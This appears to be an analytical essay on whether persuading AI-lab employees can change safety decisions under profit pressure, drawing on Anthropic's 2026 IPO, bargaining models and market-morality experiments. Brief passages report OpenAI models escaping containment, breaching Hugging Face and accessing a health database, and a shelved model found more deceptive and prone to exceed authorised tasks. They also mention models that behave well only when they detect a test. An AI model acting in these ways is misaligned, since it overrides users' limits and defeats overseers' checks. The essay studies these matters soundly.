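# Can persuading individual employees change how AI companies handle safety under profit pressure?

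## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models, and the people who build these models sometimes doubt that a planned release is safe. In the spring of 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic harm so that GPT-4o could meet a May launch date, according to three people who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal). OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and they went ahead with the launch. According to Fortune (2024), they wanted to upstage Google, which was about to present new features of its own chatbot.

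Suppose a colleague or a campaigner had persuaded one of those researchers that the model was unsafe. She could have objected, signed a letter, refused the work or resigned. The question is whether OpenAI would then have tested for longer and given up its launch date, and whether it would have done the same a year later, with less press attention and another rival about to launch. This matters most where safety means losing money or a lead over rivals, because a company needs little persuading to take precautions that require neither sacrifice.

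### Persuading people and binding companies

Advocacy aimed at individuals means trying to change what particular employees, researchers or job candidates believe or do, in the hope that their employer will then act differently. Advocacy aimed at institutions means trying to change the rules, incentives or formal decisions that bind a company, through its board, investors, customers, regulators, courts or legislatures. Much writing on the subject doesn't separate the two. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020), an early academic survey of the field, counts private talks with decision-makers, media campaigns, submissions to government inquiries, boycotts and strikes all as activism. That broad definition suits a history of a movement, but it makes it hard to tell which kind of advocacy produced a given result.

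Some campaigns take both routes. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Where profit pressure comes from

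Profit pressure is the influence of revenue, investors, staff equity and competition on a company's decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faces each of these on an unusual scale. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300 per cent, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Such growth also raises expectations for the next quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi found the third quarter disappointing because revenue had grown by "only" 45 per cent in three months.

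Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It offered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Months before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. OpenAI's own offering is still to come, perhaps as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid a costly delay.

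Staff equity puts the same pressure on the people whom campaigners hope to persuade. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, calculated from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion other units of equity, worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. The company had around 5,300 employees at the end of September. Andrew Benson, whose platform tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that the prospect of such gains had kept people from leaving, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). This is an outsider's judgement rather than a measurement, though Anthropic's low staff turnover is consistent with it.

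Competition connects these pressures. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company publishes before it sells shares), Anthropic claims that it would lose to competitors unless its models came to build their own successors, and it declines to slow down alone.

### From a message to a lasting decision

For persuasion to change what a company does, five things have to happen in order:

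1. A message reaches somebody who works, or might work, at the company.
2. It changes what that person believes.
3. The belief leads to an act, such as an objection, a refusal or a resignation.
4. The act alters a decision of the company.
5. The decision lasts after attention fades and the commercial cost returns.

The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. As an illustration, if each of the five steps has even odds, the chance is one in thirty-two, or about 3 per cent. Campaigners can make it more likely that somebody acts by approaching many people. If each of a hundred employees independently has a one-in-eight chance of hearing the message, believing it and acting, somebody will almost certainly act. But those employees share one employer, so at even odds the chance that management changes its decision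 and then keeps to it is still one in four, unless management is more likely to give way when more people act. The case for organising employees, rather than persuading them one at a time, depends largely on that possibility.

Persuasion can therefore succeed with many people and still leave the company's conduct unchanged. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists inside the organisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Such a company already accepts that the danger is real, so persuasion would have to change a narrower belief, about whether this employer ought to do something different about this model, at this cost. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may also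 think the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, and go on working there with a clear conscience.

### Leaving, objecting and being replaced

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond when they think an organisation they belong to is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Management learns little from a resignation unless the person explains it, whereas an objection comes with reasons but is easier to ignore. An objection carries more weight when the objector could credibly leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who mind most tend to go first, and the organisation loses those who would have objected most strongly. Loyalty can keep these people in the organisation long enough to object.

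Leaving can also be a form of voice. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, left in 2026 and told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. But Belfield observes that non-disclosure agreements can keep people silent even after they leave.

How much either response hurts the employer depends on replaceability, meaning how closely a replacement would do what the person who left would have done. Belfield judged in 2020 that AI staff had strong bargaining power because companies could not easily find substitutes, but expected the supply of trained people to grow. Replaceability also affects safety directly. If a careful researcher resigns and an equally skilled but less careful one takes the job, the company loses no output, and the world may be slightly worse off. Nolan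 reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If this automation continues, a resignation may hurt an AI company less than it did when Belfield wrote, although the few people who direct the models could become harder to replace.

### Four grades of outcome

Companies can respond to pressure with a statement, a written policy, changed conduct or lasting change, and these are easy to mistake for one another.

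A statement takes the least effort from a company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise is in tension with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Outsiders will be able to judge the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

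A written policy gives others something to hold a company to. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as the one commitment that actually bound the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, recounts that Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, and replaced it with a roadmap of goals it called nonbinding. Both writers are critics who infer a commercial motive. The dates fit that motive but don't prove it, though they do show that a company can drop a written safety commitment within two and a half years.

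A company can also keep a policy on paper while its daily practice stays the same, which organisational researchers call decoupling. The GPT-4o launch comes close to this. OpenAI had a new testing protocol, but staff had only a week to carry it out, and one of them said "we basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. An outsider who checked only whether a protocol existed would have missed that failure.

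Changed conduct means that the company does something different and gives something up to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to go beyond the tasks users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up a launch just before its own developer conference. Whether it has also changed how it decides on launches is a separate question. Thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 before Anthropic's listing.

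A change in conduct is durable if it continues after attention fades and the commercial cost returns. Clear examples are scarce, and the closest one in Belfield's survey concerns working conditions rather than AI safety. In November 2018, some 20,000 Google employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, a rule that sent their disputes to private arbitrators instead of courts. This kind of change can last because it costs the company little each year. Holding back a model is harder to sustain because the temptation to release returns with every new model and every move by a rival.

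### What else could explain the change

Companies also respond to accidents, laws and customers, often at the same time as they face pressure from their staff. Crediting persuasion with a decision means claiming that the company would have decided differently without it, a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

The Astra decision shows how hard it can be to identify what caused a company's decision. In the preceding months, OpenAI's models had escaped containment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, and another had accessed Australia's health system database. OpenAI had announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. Anthropic's leaders had called for a slower pace across the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive had backed them. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* lists all of this as background to the decision.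 Any of these events, or the test results alone, might have been enough to prompt it.

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by checking the order of events and what each rival explanation predicts. If staff objections stopped Astra, there should be a record of them before the decision, and of managers giving way when the test results alone would have let the launch proceed. If the tests stopped it, OpenAI would have held the model back even if no employee had objected. If the accidents stopped it, OpenAI should also have become stricter with its other models. The halt to training with external tools fits the accident explanation, while Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, pointed to the tests. Neither Rai nor The Free Press Journal mentions pressure from other employees. OpenAI changed its conduct, but on the public evidence nobody can yet credit the change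 to persuasion. However, someone may have persuaded the people who ran the tests to take up safety work years earlier.

Convincing evidence that persuading employees can change a company's handling of safety would be a case in which the persuasion came first, the company then gave up money or a lead over competitors, other explanations fit the evidence less well, and the change outlasted the publicity. We would need to see repeated failures by large, well-placed groups of staff to conclude that it doesn't work, since a single campaign can fail because it was small, late or badly argued.

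No single kind of evidence can show every step from persuading an employee to changing how a company handles safety. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message on belief, and sometimes on a small act, but no experimenter can randomly assign frontier AI developers to face a revolt by their researchers. Studies of workplaces outside AI observe real employers with money at stake, but their findings may not carry over to firms with such wealthy staff and so few rivals. Surveys and interviews record what people believe and say they have done. A small British survey cited by Belfield found that 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5 per cent of all tech workers, but it does not show what the employers did next. Company documents establish the wording and date of a commitment, and a prospectus carries legal liability for what it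 omits, but neither proves what a company does day to day. Only case histories can follow events from a first objection to a company's decision and beyond. They are few, and they over-represent conflicts that reached the press, so a manager whom a colleague quietly talked out of a launch may never appear in them.

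## The argument that profit pressure defeats individual persuasion, and the replies

A sceptic can accept that campaigners will persuade many employees and still expect AI companies to carry on as before. On this view the sequence from message to lasting decision breaks near its end, where an employee's objection has to cost the company more than caution would. The case has four premises:

1. Only companies that maximise profit stay at the frontier, because they alone can keep raising the capital and computing power that frontier models need.
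2. Somebody less worried takes the place of anyone who leaves or refuses.
3. Staff who own shares have a reason to oppose costly caution.
4. A few leaders make the decisions, so persuading the rank and file misses the target.

These premises are in tension. If competition forces every company to maximise profit, a few leaders can't have real discretion, and it hardly matters who makes the decisions. A company that could replace anybody cheaply would also have little reason to make its staff rich. Most of the replies start from one of these tensions.

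### Capital and computing power

According to the argument from capital, profit can win out over safety even when a company's leaders aren't greedy, because competition for funding determines which companies stay at the frontier. A frontier model costs more to train than a young company earns, so the company relies on investors and cloud providers who expect a return. If its leaders repeatedly turn down profitable releases, investors move their money to a rival, and researchers who want to work on the largest models follow. The careful company then drops out of the small group whose conduct matters most. Eventually the companies left at the frontier are those that put profit first, whatever their founders intended.

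Anthropic's finances give this argument some weight. Head Topics' *Anthropic's Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant's Worst Enemy* reports that the company has about $200 billion in the bank but has promised its vendors more than $900 billion over the next 19 years, or roughly $47 billion a year. The stock market valued it at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, and it now faces shareholder pressure to profit from its technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) thought this pressure might cloud safety decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release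 would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

The same finances also allow for caution, however, because a company with $200 billion in the bank can survive a late launch. Amodei told investors the week before the listing that safeguards were the limiting factor in deploying Anthropic's models, and the company had put sales at risk earlier in the year by holding one model back. Investors still bought about $81 billion of shares. Sales had grown more than elevenfold in a year, so the delay had caused them little noticeable loss. Investors accepted caution from a company that was growing very fast, which is weaker evidence of how they would treat one that was falling behind.

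Some precautions also reduce competitiveness too little for this kind of selection to eliminate them. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a company can often gain a large safety benefit for a very small "tax" on its competitiveness. Rivals are more likely to adopt a safeguard once the company has made it inexpensive and practical. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, says he is not a neutral party. His reply also does not address precautions that would make a company much less competitive.

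A more general reply is that a frontier AI company needs researchers as well as capital. Losing researchers would reduce its earnings, so even a company that cares only about profit has to consider what would make them leave. Profit pressure therefore makes the company take staff objections into account when those staff are expensive to lose.

### What it costs to lose people

Belfield's account of bargaining power remains the fullest attempt to say when AI staff are expensive to lose. One side has bargaining power when a failure to agree hurts the other side and it can bear its own losses. Belfield took five conditions from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis and judged that four of them favoured AI workers in 2020:

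- **The product.** Online services need constant upkeep, so a dispute hurts quickly. Companies that sell to the public also fear bad publicity more than those with a few large clients.
- **The way it is made.** The work needs rare skills, and a company cannot continue with a skeleton crew.
- **The labour market.** High salaries suggested that demand exceeded supply. Estimates of the talent pool ran from about 22,000 people to 300,000, so nobody knew by how much.
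- **Commitment to acting together.** AI researchers attended the same few conferences, shared norms of responsibility, and had shown that they would resign over principle.

The structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few technology workers belong to unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield's paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that researchers individually have a lot of power as a result. The remark is stronger evidence because it comes from an employer, but it dates from 2019. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) calls AI workers critical sites of intervention but relies on Belfield for the claim that scarce talent gives them power, so it adds no new measurement. In a more recent filing, Anthropic describes competition for qualified employees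 as exceptionally intense and says it has escalated significantly. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* adds that the company had more than 600 open roles and offered base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for one senior grade of software engineer. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the salaries are better evidence that these employees are hard to replace.

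An illustrative example shows how scarcity turns into pressure. Suppose that *n* employees threaten to leave unless their company cancels a launch. Let *p* be the chance that each of them carries out the threat, *c* the cost of replacing one of them, and *G* the profit the company would forgo by giving in. A company that looks only at expected profit yields when

*p* × *n* × *c* > *G*.

If *G* is $500 million, *p* is 0.5 and *c* is $20 million, one person puts $10 million at stake. That is a fiftieth of what the company would lose by yielding, so management can ignore her. It takes 50 people to reach the threshold and 51 to exceed it. These numbers are not estimates for a real company. Anthropic's most recent quarterly sales were about $17 billion, or roughly $185 million a day, so a long delay to an important model could cost far more than $500 million. If *G* were $5 billion, the threshold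 would rise to 500 people, nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff.

The formula treats each departure as a separate loss, which probably understates the power of a group. People may be more willing to carry out a threat if colleagues will leave with them, so *p* can rise with *n*. The cost per person also rises if those who leave belong to the same team, since nobody remains to train their successors. If *p* were only 0.1, as it might be when people make their threats alone, the company in the first example could ignore up to 250 such people. This is one reason to expect management to give way more readily to an organised group than to the same number of people objecting separately.

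The formula also shows a weakness in the scarce-talent reply. The people most worried about safety often work on safety, and their employer may not lose much revenue when they leave. For a researcher whose tests slow down launches, *c* could be close to zero or negative in the short run. The researchers whose departure would hurt the company most are those who make models more capable, and many of them chose that work because they wanted it to succeed. Campaigners who persuade only safety staff may therefore have very little leverage, even if they persuade many of them.

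Some employees will threaten to leave if the company becomes too cautious. If it announced a pause, those who wanted to keep building might move to a rival, and management would have to weigh the two groups. If 60 people threatened to leave over a launch and 40 equally valuable people threatened to leave over its cancellation, the net pressure for caution would equal that of only 20 people. OpenAI's staff used this kind of leverage in November 2023, when most of them threatened to resign unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed.

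An employer can also remove objectors before more employees join them. OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, a charge they dispute, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

### Candidates who set conditions

People with a job offer have leverage that most critics of a company lack, because the company already wants them and they have not yet signed anything. They can ask how many people work on safety, who may stop a release, or whether the company protects staff who report problems, and can make acceptance depend on the answers. If they decline, they can say why. The recruiter then has to explain the loss to a manager, and if enough candidates give the same reason, it becomes a known obstacle to hiring.

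In the bargaining example, candidates have a higher *p* than employees because they can walk away more easily, with no colleagues to leave behind and no shares waiting to vest. They have a lower *c* because the company loses only the difference between them and the next person on its list. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *c* is $2 million. One candidate then puts $1.6 million at stake, enough to win a concession that costs the company $1 million. Stopping a launch worth $500 million would take more than 300 such candidates. On these illustrative figures, candidates can obtain a better reporting channel or another post on a safety team, but can do very little about a release date.

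The evidence that job candidates have won safety concessions by bargaining before they join is anecdotal. A promise made to one recruit is also hard to enforce, because few outsiders know about it and the recruit loses that bargaining power after joining. Candidates could ask for a commitment that outsiders can check, such as a published policy, but the company could still drop it later.

### The fear of becoming the wrong employer

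Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that companies respond to the mere prospect of losing people. In late 2026 he argued that they are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the talent they need. This can work without any employee making a threat, as long as managers believe that a scandal will lead to resignations and declined offers. He adds that many people inside the companies sincerely want to do the right thing. He also thinks pressure on AI companies has a remarkable record for the modest effort put into it.

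His own example partly supports that claim. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary, acting through a single court, could have halted the training of a model for safety reasons. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to object. The company had already faced fierce criticism online, and Amodei conceded that this was among the things it could have handled better. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that limited what states could do. According to Wiblin, the promised changes would still not let a state stop a dangerous training run, which was the power he cared about most. The company agreed to revise a draft after outside criticism, and gave up little in the short term by doing so. His account doesn't show whether it acted because it feared losing staff or because it was worried about its standing with legislators.

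Karnofsky describes how the same mechanism could favor safety. If a company recruits better because people see it as responsible, its competitors have to become more responsible to keep up. But he also expects that if a company gave up the race, its rivals would find recruiting easier, because they would attract people who want to be at the frontier and win. Both can be true, since researchers want different things from an employer. The strength of Wiblin's argument depends on how many of the scarcest researchers would choose an employer for its safety record, and employers' general fear of bad publicity doesn't show how many would.

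### When rivals make up the delay

Even if employees win a delay, competitors may undo much of its effect. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that too many of those involved in the AI race either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and he expected them to be delighted if Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. He therefore rejects the common view of the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. He also thought that if everyone in the world who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, others would take the capital and much of the talent, and progress would slow only slightly.

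As a second example, suppose a company delays its work by six months and rivals make up 80 per cent of the lost progress. The field then slows by 6 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 months. If rivals made up half, the field would slow by three months, and if they all waited too, it would slow by six.

The 1.2-month figure measures only the pace of the field. A company that spends six months testing and repairing its own model gets the full benefit of that work when it releases the model, though the public benefits less if customers have meanwhile switched to a less carefully tested product. The 80 per cent therefore matters less for a fault in one company's model than for a danger that comes from the speed of the entire industry.

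Rivals may also react to the reason for a delay. If a leading company stopped and said publicly that it didn't know how to make its next model safe, governments might intervene, and employees elsewhere might ask their own managers why they were continuing. The share that rivals made up would then fall. But it could exceed 100 per cent if researchers who left in frustration made a competitor faster than the delayed company had been. Karnofsky's hypothetical, in which worried people simply withdraw, leaves out any effect their warning might have on those who remain.

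Since that interview, Anthropic's leaders have called for a slower pace across the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive has publicly agreed. At least two leading companies now say they would prefer to coordinate, which Karnofsky did not think described the race well. Such statements are easy to make, and these two don't show what Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer would do. The premise that somebody else will always fill the gap when one company slows down is weaker than it was in 2025, but no leading company has yet tested it with a long delay.

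### Shares and the cost of caution

Staff equity could discourage the employees who have bargaining power from using it. NPR gives an estimate of $232 billion for the equity held by Anthropic's employees, an average of about $44 million each. If a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper, equal to between five and thirteen years of base pay at the rates the company offers senior engineers. Holdings differ greatly between early and recent employees, and taxes and rules on selling reduce what anyone can collect.

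This loss matters less to a lone objector than it first appears. If her objection has one chance in a thousand of causing the delay, her expected loss from the fall in the share price is $4,400. Dismissal is a greater threat to her, because people who lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested shares. But members of a group large enough to stop a launch can expect to cause the fall in price and lose money themselves. Owning shares therefore discourages collective action most, even though it is the kind of action most likely to succeed.

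Employees could also use their shares against the bodies meant to protect safety. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over a delayed release, Anthropic's founders and employees might join together to neutralise the control rights of the trust that oversees the company. This is legally possible, but he did not claim to know how they would vote.

Anthropic tries to hire people who would accept losing the value of their shares. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would react if Anthropic gave up building advanced AI because of the danger and left their shares worthless. One anonymous candidate admitted they would not be happy, in an account that The Free Press Journal calls unverified. Amodei has also said that the company tries to hire people "oriented toward the public benefit", although this means passing over otherwise qualified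 candidates and is "painful in the short run", Head Topics reports. A company that turns down qualified people for this reason presumably believes that motives differ and matter. But candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants, and they may feel differently once their shares are worth millions.

Critics have proposed firmer measures. *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* suggests that someone should sit down with every new employee and explain that the company plans by default to pause at some point, and that their equity might then collapse in value. Staff could then hardly claim that a pause had broken a promise to them. A company could also pay more of each salary in cash, buy back shares from employees, or plan in advance what its engineers would do during a pause, so that they had less reason to leave for a rival. Each measure would make caution easier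 for staff to accept but would also remove some of the reward that helps a company recruit.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and someone who has cashed in even a small part of a fortune can afford to resign. Before the listing, leaving might have meant giving up shares that nobody could yet sell. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to raise its price, though not entirely, because a higher price would leave them more to give away.

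### A few leaders decide

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the company's leaders chose the launch date, not the staff who doubted the tests. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR. Thousands of employees have no formal say in the largest decisions. A campaigner who persuades a few hundred of them at random may not reach anyone who can stop a release.

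But the few people who decide are individuals who can be persuaded too, so the premise that only a few decide is an argument about whom to approach. A company's rules can make one leader decisive. Dissolving Anthropic's trust would require the approval of all seven founders as well as a majority of voting shareholders, so a single founder could preserve it by refusing. Persuading that founder might achieve more than persuading many engineers.

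Those who favour a targeted approach would begin with a decision, such as whether to use a new model inside the company before outsiders have tested it. They would find out who makes that decision in practice, who may not be the most senior person, and bring them a specific request and the reasons for it. Raising general concern among the staff seems wasteful by comparison, because if campaigners cannot say which decision they want to change, the people they persuade are unlikely to work it out for them.

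There is still a case for persuading ordinary employees. Outsiders often don't know who makes a decision, and they can't foresee every decision that will matter. The engineer who runs a test sees an alarming result before any executive does, and a leader willing to stop can do so only if that engineer recognises the problem and reports it. In a company of a hundred people, staff concerns can reach the top in a few conversations. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and people in large organisations tend to do what earns them promotion. A team that gets credit for passing a safety test may adjust its model to the test, even if everyone on the team is worried about the danger the test was designed to find.

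Belfield also borrows from political science the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Employees can hold a veto without appearing in any company charter, because executives cannot build a product alone. A veto protects the status quo, so it works best when management wants to start a new kind of work that many employees will not do. Staff are weakest when they want to stop work that is already under way. At a frontier AI developer, building and releasing more capable models is the status quo, so staff who oppose it must withhold their labour while colleagues carry on.

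Access to a leader doesn't guarantee a different decision either. Amodei already accepts that the danger is real, so a campaigner would have to change what he believes about rivals, investors or the value of being ahead. The argument about who fills the gap applies here too.

### Whether automation will end the leverage

Many who accept that AI staff have had bargaining power think the staff will soon lose it. Belfield identified three things that could weaken it: a larger supply of trained people, a shift from research to more routine work, and looser bonds among workers who no longer all know one another from a few small conferences. He did not consider that AI systems might do the research. If they can, threatening to resign gives staff little leverage, because the company needs fewer people and can replace those who leave with more computing power.

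This appears to have begun. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic has also told investors that its models perform a growing share of its research. In the bargaining example, if automation cuts *c* from $20 million to $10 million, the number of people needed to reach the threshold rises from 50 to 100.

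Faster development doesn't by itself show that losing a researcher costs a company less, because an AI system can either replace a researcher or make the one who directs it more productive. If each remaining person accounts for twice as much output, *c* may double and 25 people would be enough. The profit at stake may also change, since a month of delay costs more when the field moves faster. The table shows these possibilities with *p* held at 0.5. All figures are illustrative.

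| What changes | Profit forgone (*G*) | Cost of replacing one person (*c*) | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500m | $20m | 50 |
| AI replaces researchers | $500m | $10m | 100 |
| AI makes each researcher more valuable | $500m | $40m | 25 |
| AI replaces researchers, and delay costs more | $1bn | $10m | 200 |
| Each researcher is more valuable, and delay costs more | $1bn | $40m | 50 |

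In the autumn of 2026, when its models were already doing much of the work, Anthropic had 600 vacancies and complained of intense competition for staff. So far, automation has not made the company indifferent to whom it employs. It may instead have given a few senior researchers more leverage and many junior ones less, a change that campaigners would miss if they only counted supporters.

Safety research might take longer to automate than other work. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test cannot be the sole judge of its successor, so people have to check too. Safety researchers' leverage depends on whether the company insists on such checks even when they delay a launch. If it doesn't, it can skip their work even when that work can't be automated.

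If employees really are about to lose their leverage, it would make sense to use it to secure arrangements that outlast it. The effect of delaying one model ends when the next one arrives. Staff could use the same threat to obtain access for outside evaluators, a protected channel for complaints, or support for a law, any of which might still constrain the company after it no longer needed those employees. Companies can weaken such arrangements later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, so their value depends on who else can enforce them.

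### Which premises evidence could settle

The premise that frontier companies maximise profit is only partly empirical. If a sceptic explains every costly precaution as an investment in reputation, no conduct could count against it. The premise becomes testable once someone states in advance what a profit-maximising company would never do. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can measure how the price moves when the company announces a safety delay, and whether lenders and suppliers then offer it worse terms. A delay during a bad quarter would be the most informative case. If Anthropic held a model back after missing a revenue target, and still raised money and stayed at the frontier, the premise would be in doubt.

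How far replacement offsets one person's refusal or one company's delay is an empirical question. A company could record how long important posts stay empty, what happens to a project when people leave it, and whether their successors raise fewer objections, though outsiders would have to infer most of this from job advertisements and published work. Laboratory experiments can isolate how far other people undo one person's refusal. Researchers could estimate how much rivals offset a company's delay by comparing the rivals' release dates and spending before and after it, but companies delay models too rarely to provide a reliable average any time soon.

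Evidence on equity should be easier to find. If shares turn employees against caution, those with the most unvested stock should sign fewer letters and support fewer delays than colleagues in similar jobs, and some should become bolder after they sell. People who care less about safety may also stay longer and accumulate more shares, which would make a simple comparison misleading. A change in the rules on selling shares would be a fairer test because it affects everyone on the same day, regardless of their views.

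Finding out who really decides requires records of particular cases. If a release went ahead over the written objections of many staff, and then stopped after one executive changed her mind, that would support the view that persuading rank-and-file employees targets the wrong people. But if a trusted engineer had persuaded her, the case would be evidence for both sides.

No measurement can settle whether a person may keep doing work she believes is dangerous on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Karnofsky accepts that when everyone would rather stop, each person should do what would be best if others did the same. But he denies that AI is such a case, and much of the dispute over whether worried employees should quit or stay depends on whether he is right.

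## Experiments and workplace studies from outside AI

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is an old defence that economists call the replacement excuse. They can test it in a laboratory by offering people money to allow some harm and varying whether the harm could still happen if they refused. These experiments are relevant to the third step between a campaigner's message and a lasting decision, where a belief has to lead to action. They don't cover the first two steps, because nobody tries to change the participants' minds. Studies of ordinary companies cover the later steps.

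### A mouse or ten euros

Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment of this kind, "Morals and Markets", in *Science* in 2013. Participants could take money or save the life of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus animals from research laboratories, which would have killed all of them without the experiment. Some participants decided alone. Others bargained in a market, where a mouse died if a buyer and a seller agreed on a price. One version had a single buyer and seller. Another had many of each, so anyone who refused a deal could expect a competitor to make it.

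In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 45.9 per cent of people who decided alone accepted a mouse's death for €10. In the larger market, 75.9 per cent accepted it for that sum or less, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. Choices about ordinary consumer goods differed little between the two settings. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

In every condition, some people refused. According to a passage from the paper quoted on the web page *Markets Tempt*, 22.2 per cent of people never traded in the two-person market and 24.1 per cent never traded in the larger one. When Falk and Szech offered a range of sums to people who decided alone, 27.1 per cent refused even €50. About the same share of people therefore agreed for €10 in the larger market as for €50 when deciding alone.

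Breyer and Weimann (2013) soon disputed this interpretation in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, calling it unfounded and arguing that the same results support the opposite conclusion. *Morals and Markets*, a response in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, argues that Falk and Szech changed more than one thing between conditions, and that the wording of the task or the experimenters' behaviour may have influenced the participants. A falling price is also not good evidence of falling standards, since competition can lower prices without changing anyone's values.

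The most serious problem, which a replication revealed, is that people who decided alone made only one choice, while traders went through several rounds. In *Does market interaction erode moral values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, then added conditions to separate the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. The difference disappeared when people outside the market also decided repeatedly, so the researchers attribute the erosion to repeated play.

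An engineer persuaded not to help with one risky release will face a similar choice when the next model is ready. If people's resistance weakens with each decision, the engineer may not keep refusing, even at a company with no rivals.

### When one willing person is enough

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes an experiment with no market, in which people could still excuse a harmful choice on the grounds that it might not change the outcome. The three economists recruited 252 people, mostly undergraduates, and showed them a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Each of 124 participants decided alone whether to save one mouse or take €10. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone who chose the money received €10, whatever the others did, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice died.

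A person in these groups was pivotal, meaning her choice changed the outcome, only if the other seven all refused the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of people deciding alone. If the group setting made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The figure for people deciding alone is almost exactly the one from 2013, and the two papers may share those participants, in which case they are not fully independent evidence.

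A short calculation explains why a group member might take the money against her own values. Let *c* be the worth she puts on the eight mice, counted in units of €10, and let *p* be the chance that she is pivotal. Refusing costs her one unit and saves the mice with probability *p*. If she cares only about consequences, she refuses when

*p* × *c* > 1.

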